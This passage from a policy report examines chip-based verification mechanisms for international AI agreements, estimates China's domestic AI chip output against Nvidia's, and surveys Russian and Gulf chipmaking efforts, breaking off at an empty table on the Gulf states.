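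This arrangement suits a customer who trusts Nvidia and wants to know whether anyone else has tampered with a machine, but not a rival state that also has to doubt Nvidia.

The table shows the usual division of powers and what a verifier loses if the maker takes orders from the state under inspection.

| Mechanism | Who installs the key? | Who approves firmware? | Who can revoke it? | What is lost if the maker answers to the inspected state? |
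|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The maker, during manufacture | The maker | The maker can cancel a chip's certificate; the verifier can stop accepting its replies | Proof that the reply came from that chip. The maker could put a copy of the key in another machine |
| Usage log | The maker, during manufacture | The maker, unless it hands this power to the verifier | The maker can cancel the certificate; the verifier can reject the chip's records | Confidence that the records are true and complete |
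| Licence | The maker installs the chip's identity and puts the regulator's public key in the firmware | The maker, unless it hands this power to the verifier | The regulator can stop renewing; the maker can replace the regulator's key | The power to stop the chip. The maker could sign firmware that ignores licences |

A usage log or licence loses its value if the firmware falsifies the log or doesn't enforce the licence. A location check keeps some value even with an unfriendly maker, because it physically limits how far away the signing machine can be.

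The parties could share some of these powers. Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each licence, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that a single stolen key would not be enough to forge a licence. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the verifier can see licences but can't refuse them. A few chips belonging to the inspected state would approve the licences, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. A state might accept this more readily, because no rival could switch off its data centres. But its other chips would still need firmware that stops them from running without a licence.

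Transferring firmware approval to the verifier would address that dependence more directly, but the verifier would still have to inspect the chip and its design to rule out copied keys and back doors.

### The security record of commercial chips

Even if the maker is honest, a chip's owner may be able to break its security. Baker and colleagues call the record of commercial security features mixed at best. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated protections from leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology.

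Some products have become much harder to hack. In the early to mid-2010s, iPhone owners often removed Apple's software restrictions. Publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update. AI chips have received less security attention. Baker and colleagues found that makers rarely ask leading outside experts to attack their designs, and that Nvidia's GPUs lack a section devoted only to security. Extra protection can also slow a chip down, which gives companies that compete on speed a reason to limit that protection.

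Physical access is the larger difficulty. In October 2025, Intel acknowledged in its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue had extended a physical attack on its confidential computing to newer server processors. Intel did not treat this as a flaw to fix, because it considers such physical attacks outside what the technology is meant to stop. That makes sense in an ordinary cloud data centre, where the operator guards the building and customers mainly worry about malicious software, but under an arms-control agreement the operator is the one suspected of cheating.

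The protection can be useful without being perfect. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker: companies avoiding rules, well-funded groups outside government, and states. For the first two, breaking the protection should cost more than complying. A state's laboratories could probably break the protection on any single chip, but Ansari thinks that altering thousands of chips one by one is implausible even for a state, and that inspectors could look for signs of tampering. The more serious threat from a state is a back door inserted during design or manufacture, which would be present in every chip in a production run.

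Domestic production makes disabling the logs much easier. To disable them on 100,000 foreign chips, a state has to steal the maker's key, find a flaw it can exploit on all of the chips, or physically attack many of them. If the state controls the maker, it needs only one signed firmware release, and inspectors looking for physical damage will find none.

### How ready are these mechanisms?

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Some have more than one rating because a basic version is closer to use than a secure one. These are the ratings for the mechanisms most relevant here:

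| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Location checks with strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D |
| Counting a chip's calculations in hardware | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training, including Shavit's snapshots | Requires R&D |
| Licences that hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Training that several parties must approve with signatures | Speculative |

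Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has since put a cooperative form of location checking into wider use. The other ratings support Ansari's main finding that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are the least mature. Ansari names on-chip metering, proof of training and hardware enforcement in particular. The main weakness of proof of training is that nobody has yet produced a protocol that is both provably secure and efficient enough for the largest runs.

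The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature, made without an expert panel, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. The ratings also look more pessimistic than Petrie's 2024 estimate that a licensing prototype might take three months and a sturdier version six. But Petrie was describing a firmware update for existing chips and accepted that it would be vulnerable to physical attack. Ansari's lower rating applies to hardware-enforced licences.

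The pattern has exceptions that matter for domestic chips. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now and places it at the core of a treaty. Power monitoring is ready in a coarse form and also suits a treaty well. Neither depends on trustworthy chip firmware. A hostile maker could undermine most of the mechanisms that still need years of research.

Existing treaty proposals reflect this to some extent. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors, four include verification features on the chip, and only three include firmware licensing. Koopmanschap and Barten see licences mainly as a way to reduce inspectors' work. Their own last resort is to gather all the chips in monitored buildings and cut the power, which works on an Ascend chip as well as on an H100.

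There is little time to develop and deploy the on-chip mechanisms. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop sufficiently secure hardware. Ansari adds four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, so work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Chipmaking is concentrated enough that a few governments can demand such features. Ansari expects this to last until about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. The pessimistic date assumes that developers learn to spread training across many sites and that countries under export controls build their own chip factories.

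## How much AI computing power can China make for itself?

The case against hardware-based verification assumes that China makes enough AI chips to undermine it, or soon will. Sales figures seem to support this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before export controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% and Huawei 28%, according to the market research firm IDC, cited in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

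In a 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap, however, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia that year. Both figures can be right, because IDC counts chips sold in China, while Epoch AI measures the total capacity of the chips each company makes for all markets. IDC's figure helps to show how much of China's computing American schemes would miss, while Epoch AI's helps to show how much they would miss worldwide.

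### From chips to computing capacity

Huawei can't finish an Ascend chip without memory. Epoch AI therefore estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source in 2026, and how many chips that memory would complete:

| Ascend model | Likely source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory than HBM, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
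| 910C | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million is nearly twice the 800,000 Ascends that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, and it matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to sell 5.9 million in 2026, so Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia.

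The next step is to convert the chips into H100-equivalents. Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The newer 950 manages only about half an H100. A rough calculation gives

430,000 × 0.76 + 1,070,000 × 0.5 ≈ 860,000

which is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s, because its current models are much more powerful than the H100, which it began shipping in 2022. With a quarter of the chips and about a seventh of the capacity per chip, Huawei ends up with roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output. Even at the favourable end of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei reaches only 6%.

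The same conversion makes IDC's market shares hard to interpret. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, and Huawei shipped 572,000. IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it counted, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments would amount to about 100,000 H100-equivalents if all were H20s, a weakened model designed for China, and 1.7 million if all were B300s. Huawei's shipments amount to between 290,000 and 430,000, depending on the mix of 950s and 910Cs. Nvidia's 34% share could therefore represent far less computing power than Huawei's 28%, or several times as much.

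H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic capacity. To answer a user's question, a chip also has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed can matter more. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic capacity but is arguably better at running finished models, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out. Huawei also looks somewhat better when compared on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend chips that Huawei can build with Chinese HBM will have about 1% of the arithmetic capacity of Nvidia's output in 2028, but 3.2% of its memory bandwidth.

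### Foreign parts in domestic chips

Many of the chips in China's domestic total contain foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK hynix. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and the 910C joins two large ones.)

Huawei got the dies despite export controls. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another Chinese company, Sophgo. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery and maintains that it complied with all regulations. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies, which would be enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs.

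On 2 December 2024, the United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with full compliance due on 31 December. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis's study of the supply chain (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), Samsung legally shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Together with earlier shipments and other suppliers, this gave China 13 million stacks. Each Huawei 910C chip needs eight, so the stockpile could equip about 1.6 million chips. More HBM arrived later inside non-functional chips, which let sellers ship it without declaring it as HBM. SemiAnalysis thinks this route has closed.

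The 910C runs Huawei's firmware, so a chip made almost entirely of Taiwanese and Korean silicon is no more subject to an American licensing scheme than one made entirely in China.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. Without that stockpile or smuggling, Huawei would have enough Chinese HBM for only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million Ascend chips. Domestic supplies could also cover the 750,000 chips that use slower memory, so about two-thirds of the year's output does not depend on foreign memory. However, those 750,000 chips, half of the total, are a model that Huawei designed to work around a shortage.

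### Memory

HBM is the tightest limit. Manufacturers make it by thinning memory dies, stacking eight or more and connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces ordinary memory in large volumes but only recently began making HBM in quantity. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will start 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so growth in wafer starts mostly raises chip output the following year.

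Huawei also has to share the supply of HBM with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, which want it for their own chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's portion of CXMT's output will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte:

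73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

In 2028 the factors are about 11 and 9, which multiply to a gap of about 100. More memory therefore helps Huawei a lot, but Nvidia's faster chips cancel out much of the gain.

### Fabrication and yield

SMIC, China's leading chip factory operator, makes most of Huawei's newer processors. Export controls keep it from buying ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so it uses an older type and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030, because China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

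Older processes also affect yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, a large die is more likely to catch one. The yield *Y* for a die of area *A* is then roughly

Y = e^(−D·A)

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. In Epoch AI's example, a factory that gets a 70% yield on a phone chip of 137 mm² would get only 12% on an AI die of 800 mm². At the same defect rate, the formula gives about 18% for one of the 910C's 665 mm² dies and 35% for one of the 950's, which measure about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller when it moved more production from TSMC to SMIC. That would also help to explain why the 950 has less arithmetic capacity than its predecessor.

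The example shows the effect of size, not SMIC's actual results. Blablová and Rahman cite 2025 reports of SMIC yields below 50% for this class of process, compared with 90% at TSMC.

Low yields make each chip more expensive, but they have not been what limits Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC gave all that capacity to Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Huawei has also been building its own factories. The researchers concluded that China could make many more AI processors than it could supply with memory.

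### Packaging

Because SMIC can't shrink its transistors much further, Huawei has to put more silicon in each package. Huawei's earlier roadmap called for the 970, due in 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950. A newer SMIC process would increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more of them. In September 2026 Huawei raised the target to a sevenfold increase over two generations. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) attributes part of the increase to a design that works with less precise numbers, which lets the same silicon do more calculations.

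If one connection in a large package fails, Huawei can lose several good dies and their scarce memory. But China has decades of experience in assembling chips for foreign customers, and it can still import many of the tools for the next method, which bonds dies directly on top of each other. Huawei calls its version LogicFolding and is trying it on phone chips first. It plans to use the method in Ascends from 2030. Phone chips are much easier to stack because they are small and run cool. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of all two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, compared with only about 1% of two-layer stacks of 800 mm² dies.

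Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's standard rack, and a planned system would join 8,192. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive. Larger systems can use the available chips more efficiently, but they don't increase the supply.

### Software

A chip reaches its rated capacity only if software keeps it busy. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, has had far longer to mature than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that developers often described CANN as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei sent engineers to large customers to help them convert their programs.

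Software may improve faster than the factories do. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they have a strong reason to find and fix CANN's faults, and Huawei has made much of the code public. Until those faults are fixed, the figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents probably overstates how much useful computing Huawei's chips provide.

### Output to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI projects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei will make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. The Huawei figure excludes chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, because Huawei's roadmap shows no plans for more of them.

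Smuggling could add to this. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, it would make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

Epoch AI has a rougher, deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but about as much as China could make in a decade at its 2028 rate. The limits on Chinese output are therefore much weaker evidence about the 2030s than about the next two years.

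### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how many chips Huawei would make in 2025 differed by a factor of four. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations) collects several of the lower estimates.

| Source | Estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 AI chips from all Chinese makers |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 Ascends |
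| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 Ascends |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 Ascends |
| IDC's count of shipments in China | 812,000 Huawei chips |

IDC's count, reported in 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展*, supports the higher estimates. The lower ones make more sense as estimates of what Chinese factories could produce on their own. Huawei shipped at least twice that many chips because it had stockpiled dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung.

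SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 was less accurate. It expected China to run short of foreign memory by the end of 2025. It predicted that without more, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026, and that without smuggling, it would make fewer than in 2025. Instead, Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first six months of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier. SemiAnalysis was close in estimating that there would be enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. But it had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei then designed the 950PR to use slower memory.

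McGuire's most aggressive scenario assumed 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, far above most forecasts at the time. Even in that scenario, Huawei's computing output came to only 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI got a similar result from different chip counts, so the conclusion that Huawei is far behind doesn't depend much on which count is right.

Huawei's own announcements fit these estimates. In September 2026 it reported more than 1,000 Ascend 910C "supernodes" in use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each is a full 384-chip CloudMatrix system, they contain at least 384,000 chips, about two-fifths of the 907,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by March. At the same event, Huawei admitted that it couldn't keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei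 pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

Chinese chipmakers are likely to keep gaining market share, partly because Beijing encourages companies to buy from them. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put their combined share above half by July 2026, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported a forecast that Huawei and Cambricon would dominate. But China could still be short of chips, because Chinese makers' share also rises when Nvidia sells less, and Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44% in the year to mid-2026. Even if 90 of every 100 AI chips sold in China were Huawei Ascend 950s and only ten were Nvidia B300s, the B300s would provide over a third of the computing power.

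### The smaller makers

Huawei's chips make up more than three-quarters of the domestic computing capacity that ChinaTalk counted. These are its figures for the next four makers, with IDC's market shares for the first half of 2026:

| Maker | Chips sold to date | H100-equivalents | Share of shipments in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 7% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 4% |
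| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 5% |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 3% |

Most of these chips have less than a fifth of an H100's capacity, and Cambricon's have about a quarter. They add little computing power but would complicate an agreement, because a scheme that relied on the chips' own features would need a trustworthy security module and firmware from each of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks.

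### What domestic chips do in practice

Chinese chips have made the most progress in inference, which means running a finished model. In December 2026 the developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950s already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Huawei designed one version of the chip, the 950PR, for the first stage of inference, when the model processes the user's whole prompt. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. The model then writes its answer piece by piece and rereads its weights for each piece, so the version for this stage, the 950DT, has faster memory.

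Training has been harder. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western hardware for more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Li reported in July 2026 that Nvidia still led in training the most capable models.

However, Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs as well as inference, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Meituan, best known for food delivery, reported training a model with one trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, a case that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If those chips were as powerful as 910Cs, the cluster had a rated capacity equal to about 38,000 H100s. An agreement that limited large training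 runs could not treat Chinese chips as suitable only for inference.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of how much domestic computing China can gather in one place. Cottier and Bye estimated its capacity without any help from Huawei:

1. They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on each building.
2. From the size and type of the units, they estimated how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings came to 286 megawatts.
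3. They looked for steam and for moving fans to see which buildings were in use, and found signs of activity at three.
4. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened.

The estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the method indicates the site's scale but could easily miss tens of thousands of chips.

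Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity as Horinger.

### What American schemes would miss

ChinaTalk's count makes it possible to estimate how much AI computing lies beyond the reach of schemes that depend on American-designed chips. Its central estimates, which run to about the end of 2025, are:

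- 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese makers
- 460,000 from legal imports
- 452,000 from smuggled chips
- about 1.03 million that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese makers supplied about half of the capacity inside China and about a third of everything Chinese developers could use. The second share is lower because it also counts chips rented abroad, which are mostly American designs. ChinaTalk compares its count with a world total of 20 million, and Chinese-made chips would be 4.5% of that.

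The figure of one half is uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers brought in. With Epoch AI's higher estimate of 660,000, the domestic share falls to 45%. Combining the least favourable ends of ChinaTalk's ranges gives a share of under a quarter, and combining the most favourable ends gives about two-thirds.

The same method gives a rough domestic total of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, after adding Huawei's output for that year, and perhaps 3.5 million at the end of 2028, after adding Epoch AI's projection. The 2028 figure assumes that Huawei's output is somewhat lower in 2027 than in 2028.

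| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made AI computing, in H100-equivalents | 0.9 million | 1.8 million | About 3.5 million |
| Share of AI computing inside China | About 50% | 30–60% | 30–80% |
| Share of the world's AI computing | 4–5% | 3–4% | About 2% |

The ranges for China's domestic share depend more on how much it imports than on how much its factories make. For 2026, the share is about 60% if Nvidia sold only H20s in China all year at the rate of the first half, and about 30% if it sold only B300s. For 2028, the upper figure assumes no imports after 2025. The lower figure uses a scenario from McGuire in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. Each H200 counts as about one H100, so those sales would provide more than twice as much computing power as China is likely to have made for itself by the end of 2028.

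The world share falls because Nvidia's output grows quickly. Other Chinese makers could raise it slightly, and growth at Google and Amazon would lower it. Even in the implausible smuggling scenario, the 2028 share would be below 8%.

These figures measure how much computing runs on chips with foreign firmware, not how much American schemes could check. Smuggled chips are American designs, but many are older models, and their owners have good reason to keep them offline. If smuggled chips count as out of reach too, the schemes would already have missed three-quarters of the computing capacity inside China at the end of 2025.

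A small share of the world's computing is also enough for a large training run. Horinger has well under 1% of the world's AI computing, and its chips have a rated capacity of about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At 40% of that capacity, they could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about four days. That is the smaller of the two run sizes in Shavit's inspection estimates. The larger one, 13 times that size, would take about seven weeks. Weak software or slow connections between the buildings could make the runs take much longer, but a developer could still finish either one there within a year using only Huawei chips.

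## How far have Russia and the Gulf states got with chips of their own?

China can design AI chips and make many of their parts, but other states that want to depend less on American suppliers are far behind it. Russia has had its own processor designers for decades but has no factory that could make a modern AI chip. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have the money, land and energy for some of the world's largest data centres, but they buy the chips for them.

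Russia has tried to replace foreign chips without the manufacturing capacity to do it. The Gulf states can choose between suppliers, so their purchases give some idea of which conditions a buyer will accept when it could also buy from Huawei.

### Russian designers without TSMC

MCST designs the Elbrus general-purpose processors, and Baikal Electronics designs processors based on technology from the British firm Arm. Both relied on TSMC for their most advanced chips until 2022, when TSMC stopped making Russian designs after the invasion of Ukraine.

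After four years, MCST has resumed deliveries of two processors, the Elbrus-2S3 and the Elbrus-16S, from a factory in a "friendly" country, according to CNews' *В России реанимировано производство «железа» на «Эльбрусах»* (2026). CNews, a Russian trade publication, relied on four unnamed people in the industry. The factory is most likely in China, because MCST designed both chips for a 16-nanometre process and few other countries that haven't imposed sanctions on Russia can make such chips.

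The Elbrus-16S is not an AI chip. By MCST's figures, it does 1.5 trillion single-precision calculations a second, compared with 67 trillion for an H100, so about 45 of them would match one H100. The gap is much wider in the less precise arithmetic that AI models mostly use, because the H100 has special circuits for it. A third designer, Module, does make a chip for neural networks, the NM6408, but it does only about half a trillion calculations a second.

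Baikal's best-known recent demonstration was a clone of Nintendo's NES console running on one of its microcontrollers. Russian designers showed it in October 2026 as part of a display of retro video games on Russian chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian chipmakers demo homegrown RISC-V and Arm chips with retro games*. A microcontroller is a small, cheap chip for running a device, and far more factories can make one than can make a server processor.

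Domestic chips have a market where security of supply matters more than speed. An eight-core Elbrus now controls the Soyuz-5 rocket, and two more rockets due to launch in 2027 may use the same processor, according to Ведомости's *«Союз-5» получил российский восьмиядерный процессор «Эльбрус»* (2026). But an AI cluster needs thousands of processors, far more than the handful in a rocket.

The Russian government's advisers have accepted that there is no domestic substitute for foreign GPUs in AI. In October 2026, CNews reported that an official working group had proposed allowing foreign GPUs in the "trusted" systems that run critical infrastructure and state services, because Russia has none of its own. Moscow has tried hardest to remove foreign hardware from these systems.

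### What Russian factories can make

Mikron, the country's largest chipmaker, works mainly at 180 to 90 nanometres. Russia is also trying to build its own lithography machines, since it can't legally buy ASML's. The state's plans looked like this in late 2026:

| Goal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 350 nm lithography machine | First series-built machine due to reach its customer in December |
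| 130 nm lithography machine | In acceptance tests |
| 90 nm lithography machine | Ministry still choosing a contractor |
| Factory for 55–40 nm chips | Planned |
| 28 nm chips from the same factory | Planned for five years later |
| Factory for 14 nm chips | Planned for 2036 |

Dexter, who writes for the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the first machine's delivery date. Industry minister Anton Alikhanov described the status of the next two in РИА Новости's *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026) and expected the 130 nm tests to finish by the end of the year. That would roughly meet officials' 2024 promise of a 130 nm machine for 2026.

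Shilov (2026), in *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool*, says the machine is 25 years behind modern equipment and thinks volume production is unlikely before 2029. CNews reported in July that the machine's developer has also built a 150 nm electron-beam tool. It can make the masks that lithography machines print from, or draw a pattern directly on a wafer. Drawing patterns directly is slow, so the tool is better suited to prototypes and small batches than to making hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

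The targets for finer chips have slipped much further. In 2023 the ministry was aiming for 28 nm production in 2027 and 14 nm in 2030. *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* (Dexter, 2026) describes a plan to produce 28 nm chips five years after a plant starts on coarser ones. Even if the plant had opened the day the plan became public, 28 nm production would have started in 2031.

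The 14 nm factory belongs to the strategy of a new national champion, the United Microelectronics Company, which will combine Mikron's capacity with that of a second chipmaker, NM-Tech. Dexter (2026), in *В России появится завод по производству 14-нанометровых процессоров*, sets out the timetable:

- The company would spend 2027 to 2029 on preparation and on developing the manufacturing process.
- A plant for packaging and testing chips would follow in 2031.
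- The factory itself would be complete by 2036.

The programme would cost 1.1 trillion roubles, including 1.03 trillion for production capacity and 50 billion for chip design. The state and Sberbank, the country's largest bank, would provide much of the money. Sberbank also develops GigaChat, one of Russia's main AI models, so it has its own reasons to want chips made in Russia.

Dexter cites experts who see access to equipment as the main obstacle. Besides lithography machines, a 14 nm line needs machines to align, deposit, etch and measure each layer, and engineers must then tune hundreds of steps. Some Russian projects still rely on foreign machines. In August, CNews found that a planned chip plant at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan, was recruiting specialists to set up ASML equipment.

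A 14 nm factory would just meet the threshold in Shavit's 2023 verification plan, which proposed monitoring every factory that could make chips at 14 nm or below. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100s, which TSMC made with a process only slightly better than 14 nm. A V100 has about an eighth of an H100's capacity, so matching 100,000 H100s would take around 800,000 V100s. Each V100 also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Russia doesn't make, and advanced packaging, which has gone badly there so far. In 2024 the newspaper Vedomosti reported that more than half of the Baikal processors in a batch packaged in Russia were defective.

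Military needs are easier to meet, because most weapons use older kinds of chip. According to CNews, deputy industry minister Vasily Shpak said in September that Russia intends to make most key types of military chip entirely at home by 2036, with Russian design software, tools and materials. Russia could reach that goal and still import every chip it uses to train AI.

### How Russian developers get their chips

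Russia trains its models on prewar supercomputers that use older Nvidia chips, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Newer chips come through intermediaries. In 2024, an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers, by Bloomberg's count, each with eight of the best American GPUs, for a total of more than 8,000 chips.

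That trade has since shrunk. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites an estimate by the Russian firm Kodik that "parallel imports" of GPU servers (imports without the manufacturer's consent) fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Delivery now takes six months instead of two. If 50 servers arrived this year with eight GPUs each, Russia gained about 400 chips. The real number could be several times higher, because the figures come from one company and cover a trade that its participants try to hide. But the decline is consistent with the Reuters report, which describes imports of American training chips as halted.

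China is a possible replacement, since Beijing doesn't enforce American sanctions on Russia. In May 2026 Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, went to China to discuss access to its most advanced chips, but a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. Integrated systems with Chinese GPUs may go on sale in Russia in 2027, according to Ведомости's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026), but companies in the market don't yet expect them to replace Nvidia on a large scale.

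Huawei's shortage of chips at home probably explains much of this, and fear of American sanctions on the seller may explain some of it. Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026) reported that in September Gref estimated Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones and added that Chinese companies had no shortage of computing capacity. Chinese developers would hardly agree, but Gref was comparing their capacity with Russia's.

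Russia's remaining option is to use computing power abroad. Ukrainian drones attacked Russian data centres and supercomputers in 2026, and President Vladimir Putin then signed a decree that lets Russian companies use foreign data centres if the security services agree. Sberbank and Yandex, Russia's largest technology group, have not said whether they will do so.

Kazakhstan is a natural place for both companies to expand. In November its president invited them to do so, a month after a Kazakh financial group, Freedom Holding, announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips per server, that would be up to 2,400 B300s, or about 6,000 H100-equivalents. This one legal order could bring in more computing power than Russia's recorded parallel imports for the whole year.

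Nobody has shown that Russian companies will use Freedom's cluster. Freedom's founder, Timur Turlov, gave up Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business links to Russia. But if a Russian bank rented B300s in Kazakhstan, from Freedom or anyone else, the chips would pass every location check, and the bank would appear only in the operator's records.

Russia's AI thus runs almost entirely on foreign-designed chips. Nvidia approves the firmware for most of them, and no domestic chip lets Russia avoid Nvidia's keys. Russia is still not easy to check, because many of the chips date from before the war, when Nvidia's GPUs did not yet support attestation, and the owners of smuggled chips have good reason to keep them offline.

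### Four ways to be in the chip business

The Gulf states have gone much further in owning data centres and investing in chip companies than in designing or fabricating chips. Headlines about the Gulf's "AI chips" can refer to any of these activities.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
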